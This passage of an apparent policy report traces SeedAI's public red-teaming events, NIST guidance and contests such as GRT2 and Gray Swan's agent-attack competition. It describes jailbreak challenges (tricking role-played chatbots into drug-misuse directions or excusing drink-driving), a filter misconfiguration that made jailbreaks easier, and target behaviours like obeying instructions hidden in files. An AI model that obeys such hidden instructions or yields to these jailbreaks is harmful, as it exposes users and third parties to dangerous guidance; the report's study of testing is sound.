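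All of this was voluntary. Biden had tied companies' reports to red-teaming guidelines that were a separate assignment from AI 600-1, so the document in which NIST recognised the public as testers carried no reporting duty. A developer could follow its advice using only experts. NIST also acknowledged that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, meaning cases in which a system had contributed to actual harm. The agency later tried public testing itself, in an exercise under its ARIA evaluation programme.

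### SeedAI's part in these decisions

The administration had its own reasons and precedents for outside expert testing, and would probably have asked for it without SeedAI. Computer security had used outside testers for decades. The administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 and the NIST framework in January 2023, both before SeedAI's first pilot in March. The companies signed their pledges before the Las Vegas event, so its results cannot have prompted them. Mislove claimed only that the event "aligns with" the commitments.

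SeedAI and its partners have a better claim to have influenced policy on public testing. White House officials promoted the event three months ahead, helped to design it and afterwards called it a model for others. NIST's description of testing by the general public closely resembles the event, which Feffer and colleagues, whom NIST cites, had examined as one of their six cases. The resemblance makes some influence from the event likely, but SeedAI's share of that influence is unclear because its partners hosted the event and led the design of the challenges. Wilson's testimony about large and diverse groups of testers came in September 2024, two months after NIST's guidance, so it cannot have been the source of NIST's description.

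A formal submission to NIST would be stronger evidence, but the public lists show none from SeedAI. In December 2023 NIST asked for comments on its tasks under the order, and later confirmed in the Federal Register (2024) that the responses had informed its draft of AI 600-1. NIST's list of 242 submissions does not include SeedAI, AI Village or Humane Intelligence. It does include Scale AI and seven of the eight companies that supplied models for the GRT Challenge, all except Cohere. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on the rules for security research, devoted its comments to AI testing and red-teaming.

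NIST published a second list, of comments on the draft of AI 600-1, and SeedAI isn't on that one either. Thirteen entries on the first list and one on the second are anonymous, so SeedAI could still have commented. NIST also consulted people through an open working group, and SeedAI may have taken part in it or talked to officials directly. Still, the companies whose models the public had tested left a much clearer record of trying to shape the guidance than the event's organisers did.

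Carson bases his view of how advocacy works on his three-year campaign for a defence-bill amendment on interacting language models, which was unrelated to public testing. He traced the idea to conversations in about 2017. He chose the annual defence authorisation bill because Congress treats it as a must-pass law, which makes it a good bill to attach smaller proposals to. Representative Ro Khanna took up the amendment, which at first assigned the study to DARPA. It almost passed, but then DARPA objected. Carson said the agency preferred to choose its own research questions.

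In the third year, after the Senate's AI forums had made lawmakers more familiar with the subject, the advocates redirected the proposal to the Defense Department's digital and AI office, and it passed. DARPA had meanwhile started a programme, from which Carson concluded that a campaign can prompt an agency to act even when the resulting law isn't what gets the work done.

He may be right, but his account does not rule out that DARPA reached the question by itself. Interest in AI agents was growing quickly, and he said the agency's staff were still annoyed with him. He did not name the programme, so outsiders cannot compare its dates with those of his campaign. The same uncertainty applies to SeedAI's influence on public red-teaming, where policy also moved in the direction SeedAI was pushing at about the same time.

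### Federal and state rules since 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Days later he signed a new order directing officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025). The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to support Biden's order, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as LawAI notes.

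The new administration's policy comes closest to public red-teaming in one recommendation of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners should organise an "AI hackathon initiative" to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security weaknesses and how well people can control their use. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes this as crowdsourced vulnerability testing, but the participants would be "the best and brightest from U.S. academia". That group might include some of the students SeedAI took to Las Vegas, but not the arts director or the entrepreneur from Tulsa. The recommendation does not specify who would receive the findings.

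It is also unclear whether the hackathon has taken place. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Its discussion of testing covers CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and does not mention a hackathon.

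The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The advice on demographically diverse red teams in AI 600-1, a companion to that framework, would be an obvious candidate for removal too. SeedAI's argument for varied testers has therefore lost much of its official support, at least as Wilson framed it.

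Carson's request for shared computing power has had more success. The plan backed the National AI Research Resource, which the Wilson Center reports has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* cites the resource's expansion as an example of a priority that needs action from Congress to become permanent. The resource could help universities and colleges test models, though its supporters value it mainly for research and education.

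More recent federal policy favours testing by government and technical institutions over open events. CIO Dive reports that under a 2026 order from Trump, agencies will define which models are powerful enough to need early review, then ask developers for up to 30 days' access before release. Selected operators of critical infrastructure will also get early access. The TEST AI Act, a bill first introduced in the Senate in 2023, would have NIST and the Energy Department develop testbeds, which are facilities for controlled testing.

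States have binding rules, but these also rely on tools other than public testing. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Trump administration opposes many state AI rules, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court.

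## SeedAI's later events and how public testing developed

### From one large test to local events

In October 2023, two months after DEF CON, SeedAI announced Hack the Future, a series of local events to teach people to use AI models as well as test them. The Las Vegas contest had given each visitor 50 minutes at a laptop. Carson now wanted local organisations to help choose what to test, keep the data and continue the work afterwards.

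Carson told the Senate that the Hack the Future series was an expansion of AI Across America, an older SeedAI programme that had held forums in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington on access to AI education and research.

SeedAI chose Tulsa's Greenwood district for the first event. Greenwood, also called Black Wall Street, was a centre of Black-owned business until a white mob destroyed it in 1921. On the first day, residents would test models for bias using challenges chosen by Black Tech Street and other local advisers. The second day would include panels for community leaders. Carson also planned to have participants try uses of AI in "key areas of Black life" and to introduce the most promising ideas to local funders. SeedAI expected more than 300 residents, along with community college students who had attended DEF CON and would take the tools home.

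Letting residents help choose the challenges was the best idea in the plan. The Black Wall Street Times reported that some DEF CON participants noticed model outputs blaming "Black rioters" for starting the 1921 Tulsa massacre. People from Tulsa would recognise that error at once, and a local organiser could write a challenge around it that a national organiser might not think of.

Carson promised that each community organisation would own the data its participants produced, which would let it decide whether to publish. After DEF CON, by contrast, researchers had to delete their copies of the data. AI Village was to supply an open-source testing platform that other groups could reuse. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave money, and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, joined as policy partner. Carson said the events would inform decision-makers across government, but SeedAI announced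 no arrangement for sending findings to the companies whose models people would test.

### The events of 2024

SeedAI had scheduled the Greenwood event for 26 and 27 October 2023, but it was delayed. The Wilson Center's *Hack the Future* listed it for November, and The Black Wall Street Times later gave the dates as 22 and 23 February 2024. By then, Black Tech Street's founder, Tyrance Billingsley II, described the event's main purpose as showing Black residents how a language model could help them do their jobs. Wilson confirmed to the Senate that September that the event had taken place, with Black Tech Street and the White House science office as partners, but gave no attendance figure or findings.

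Wilson counted nine Hack the Future events up to that point and announced a tenth, in Houston. These are the ones that he or the hosts described:

| Event | Date | Partners or host | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood, Tulsa | February 2024 | Black Tech Street, OSTP | None given |
| South by Southwest, Austin | 2024 | Houston Community College, University of Houston, Texas Southern University | 47 students |
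| Cleveland | March 2024 | Case Western Reserve University | None given |
| Atlanta | By September 2024 | Dream Machine | None given |
| Houston | October 2024 | University of Houston (venue), AE Studio | Over 80 people |

The events differed in how much testing they involved. In Cleveland, Case Western Reserve University invited people to its law school for *Hack the Future*, to explore whether AI would reduce or worsen inequality. The invitation also advertised a talk on AI and the law but did not mention red-teaming.

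Wilson told senators that the nine events had reached "over 250 students". He also presented the DEF CON contest as a Hack the Future event with more than 2,200 users, although SeedAI did not announce the series until two months after the contest. The figure of 250 probably excludes the 220 people SeedAI and its partners took to Las Vegas. If it included them, the other events would have reached only about 30 students in total, fewer than the 47 at South by Southwest alone. Either way, the other events were small, so they suited teaching better than searching for rare faults, which takes many attempts.

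### Houston

The Houston event is the best described in the series, but the description comes from AE Studio, a software company that built a new red-teaming platform with SeedAI and first used it there. AE Studio's newsletter *Behind the scenes at Hack the Future* reports that more than 80 people, most of whom had never tried red-teaming, gathered in a University of Houston lecture hall on 11 October 2024. The newsletter ends by inviting founders to hire the company.

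Participants typed to a chatbot that played a role. In the "DoctorBot" challenge, they had to trick it into giving explicit directions for taking a controlled medicine recreationally. In "LawyerBot", they looked for a legal loophole that would make the chatbot accept drink-driving and leaving the scene of a crime. AE Studio called the platform the first of its kind because testing was as simple as exchanging text messages, though visitors to DEF CON had done much the same a year earlier. The roles probably made the exercise easier to understand for people who had never heard of prompt injection.

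AE Studio reported "hundreds of real examples of potential vulnerabilities", or at least two or three per person. Some of these may not have been actual vulnerabilities. AE Studio does not describe any judging in Houston, and judges at DEF CON in 2023 had rejected more than half of what participants submitted. AE Studio also does not name the models, so an outsider cannot tell which developer should have received the results. Neither AE Studio nor SeedAI appears to have published the findings, and there is no public evidence that any of them reached a developer or led to a fix.

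The two challenges that AE Studio describes also made little use of what SeedAI says the public brings. Anyone can see that a chatbot should not explain how to misuse medicine, and the organisers had chosen the fault in advance. A challenge written by Houston residents about something they knew well would have been a better test of the argument that a model's harms depend on context. The Houston event does support the claim that beginners can learn the basics in a day. AE Studio reported that almost everyone wanted to do more, and that people from low-income families felt they had gained access they could not have found elsewhere.

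Google and T-Mobile sponsored the event, and Google's sponsorship creates a conflict of interest. The company had supplied a model for DEF CON, and its charitable arm had already helped fund the series. A developer gains goodwill from events that introduce people to AI, especially if they produce no bad publicity about its products. There is no evidence that Google influenced the challenges or held back results, but an organiser hoping for another year's sponsorship has a reason not to press the sponsor to respond publicly to faults.

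The sponsors' money was also useful, because Hack the Future was free to attend and SeedAI, which had ended 2023 in the red, could hardly have paid for such events alone. Foundation grants later made it less dependent on technology companies. Sponsorship would be less of a worry if SeedAI published the terms, named the models and released the findings, including those about sponsors' products.

### What happened to findings elsewhere

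Other organisers went further than SeedAI in deciding what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. In August 2024, AI Village held a second contest at DEF CON, Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), which tested one model instead of eight. The model was OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

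A flaw report documents how a model departs from its stated purpose, so the institute first had to state one. Its documentation claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a companion program, WildGuard, would filter out harmful ones. The organisers made these claims too broad on purpose, to give participants plenty to disprove. A report then went through several steps:

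1. The participant collected prompts and the model's answers, and argued in writing that they contradicted the documentation.
2. Staff from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it really broke a documented claim.
3. If the report fell short, they explained why, and the participant could improve it.
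4. If they accepted it, they paid a bounty and decided whether to change the documentation.

The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide attempts where the model behaved well. Participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad answers, as CSET (2024) noted after attending. This dealt with a central weakness of the 2023 contest, in which one bad answer was enough to score.

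Most reports failed the first check, usually because they gave a single example of a known weakness. One security engineer kept submitting such examples and grew frustrated when the judges refused them. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general failure. Many people then submitted jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a safeguard, and by evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. The engineer complained again, talked it over with the judges, and went on to prove several general failures, leaving with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, which suggests that people new to the work need small rewards while they learn what good evidence looks like.

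Another participant, who had a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute changed the documentation during the event to rule out that use. This is a clear case of a developer acting on an outsider's finding, but OLMo could still give legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes harm much less likely among "responsible users". That may be true of companies building products on OLMo, but it is doubtful for someone asking a chatbot about a legal problem, who is unlikely to read the documentation.

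The reports also helped the judges find a technical mistake in the event's setup. The system should have refused outright whenever WildGuard detected a harmful request. Instead, it asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to help improve later versions of both programs.

GRT2 worked because the developer wanted it to succeed. The institute publishes its models openly, helped write the rules, and kept staff in the room for two days to answer participants' questions. A company with a closed commercial product has more to lose from a public list of flaws, and no law requires it to take part.

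The contest also exposed a difficulty with SeedAI's call for more varied testers. Judges had to decide, for example, whether an image or description of a religious figure was harmful when one culture forbids it and another celebrates it. McGregor and colleagues think they coped partly because the hackers had similar experience. A broader public would send in more of the varied reports SeedAI wants, but those would be the hardest to check, because a developer would need lawyers, doctors and people with local knowledge to judge them.

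SeedAI's visible role in GRT2 was small. Michelle Hoang, one of the paper's 13 authors, worked at SeedAI, but the paper credits other organisations with hosting, judging and supplying software. The contest also moved away from the beginners whom SeedAI recruits. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer, 2024) describes how its author won the prize for the best single submission while a research fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on technology and security.

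AI Village, which had hosted the 2023 contest, continued in this direction in 2025 with that year's contest, GRT3. In the announcement, it acknowledged that its efforts had brought in more people but that the findings came "in formats difficult for vendors to use at-scale". This problem is greater for a beginners' event that produces hundreds of chat transcripts. AI Village made GRT3 a hackathon for building better evaluations, the repeatable tests that developers run on their models. The announcement does not mention SeedAI.

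From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest that gave developers data they could reuse. They invited the public to attack 22 models, many set up as agents that could take actions with simulated tools. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, about 3.4%. The contest had 44 target behaviours, such as revealing secrets or obeying instructions hidden in a file, and the institute reviewed participants' appeals by hand.

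Companies that co-sponsored the contest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received all the attack data to test their next models against. A public ranking showed that attacks succeeded in 1.47% of conversations with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.49% with the least resistant, Llama 3.3 70B. That is more than outsiders learned in 2023, when the organisers pooled all eight companies' results. But seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so a company could still avoid embarrassment. Gray Swan did not report which weaknesses the companies had fixed. It thanked the British and American institutes and the sponsoring companies, but did not mention SeedAI in its thanks.

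Governments had mixed results with smaller exercises, in which SeedAI had no known part. In October 2024 NIST and Humane Intelligence had participants test several AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Virginia, as part of NIST's ARIA evaluation programme. In August 2025 WIRED reported that the participants had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had written a report but not published it. In late 2024 Singapore's digital regulator and Humane Intelligence also tested four models for cultural bias in Asian languages and English, and the regulator published its report within months. Publication lets others check and reuse the findings, but developers can still ignore them.

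Among these contests, those with better follow-up usually demanded more of testers. SeedAI continued to include beginners but showed no comparable follow-up. A contest could do both. At GRT2, volunteers sat with participants and helped them turn a rough discovery into an acceptable report. Hack the Future could have paired residents with experienced testers in the same way if a developer had agreed to read the results.

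### SeedAI in 2025 and 2026

SeedAI still offered public testing in the spring of 2025, as one of several activities. South by Southwest listed SeedAI sessions that March on economic opportunity, competitiveness, open innovation and deepfakes. The Salt Lake Chamber's *Utah AI Summit* advertised a hands-on red-teaming exercise "to familiarize participants with AI" at a Hack the Future event at Utah Valley University on 22 and 23 May. The rest of the programme was talks by early adopters, a workshop on problems facing Utah's businesses and public bodies, and a day on policy. Red-teaming had become a way to introduce people to AI, with no stated aim of finding faults for developers to fix.

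By December SeedAI had dropped red-teaming from the Utah schedule. TechBuzz (2025) described a $30 workshop at which five local companies would get help on stage with using AI in their operations. Carson said a key goal was to help companies "move from curiosity to action".

In 2026 SeedAI's most visible public programme was again AI Across America, which preceded Hack the Future. At its meeting at Louisiana State University on 11 May, Baton Rouge residents were asked what was and wasn't working in local uses of AI and what policymakers could learn from it (Gustavo, 2026, *20 innovation lessons worth bookmarking*). *AI Across America (in Georgia)*, a note by an attendee, Medievalitas, describes an Atlanta meeting with the software company Workday and Georgia Tech about hiring people for their skills.

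The most detailed agenda is for Birmingham, Alabama, on 14 October 2026. SeedAI's *AI Across America* lists five panels, on research investment, AI in scientific research, state and city governance, computing infrastructure, and the state's AI economy. Carson was to chair the one on scientific research. The speakers were university leaders, state legislators, officials and business figures, and no session included model testing. The infrastructure panel was to discuss what communities get from new data centres, so SeedAI was still asking who benefits from AI, though it was mainly asking people who already run institutions.

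SeedAI's longest-lasting local partnership has also moved towards training and business. The Greenwood AI Center of Excellence in Tulsa received $10.6 million of a $51 million federal award for the region's work on autonomous systems. Black Tech Street designed the center and runs it with Microsoft and SeedAI, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Microsoft and Black Tech Street Launch Greenwood Cyber + AI Lab*. One half of the center, ASPIRE, teaches people about AI and prepares them for jobs. Wilson had told the Senate that SeedAI would advise on ASPIRE and help it get computing power. The other half is a laboratory where companies and public bodies develop AI products with Microsoft engineers.

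"Responsible AI development" is one of the laboratory's four areas of work. It could include testing by residents, but public red-teaming is not among the stated aims. Unlike a two-day event, the centre gives Greenwood staff, equipment and a permanent place to work. Residents who wanted to test models regularly could do so more easily there than at a convention in Las Vegas. However, the laboratory depends on Microsoft, which sells many of the AI products they might want to examine.

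Public red-teaming is therefore no longer central to the events SeedAI advertises, though it may still matter in the policy work on AI testing that Open Philanthropy funds. Politics probably contributed to the change, because SeedAI's case for diverse testers has lost favour in Washington, while federal and state governments remain keen on AI skills and investment. The change also returns SeedAI to the purpose it had before it took up testing.
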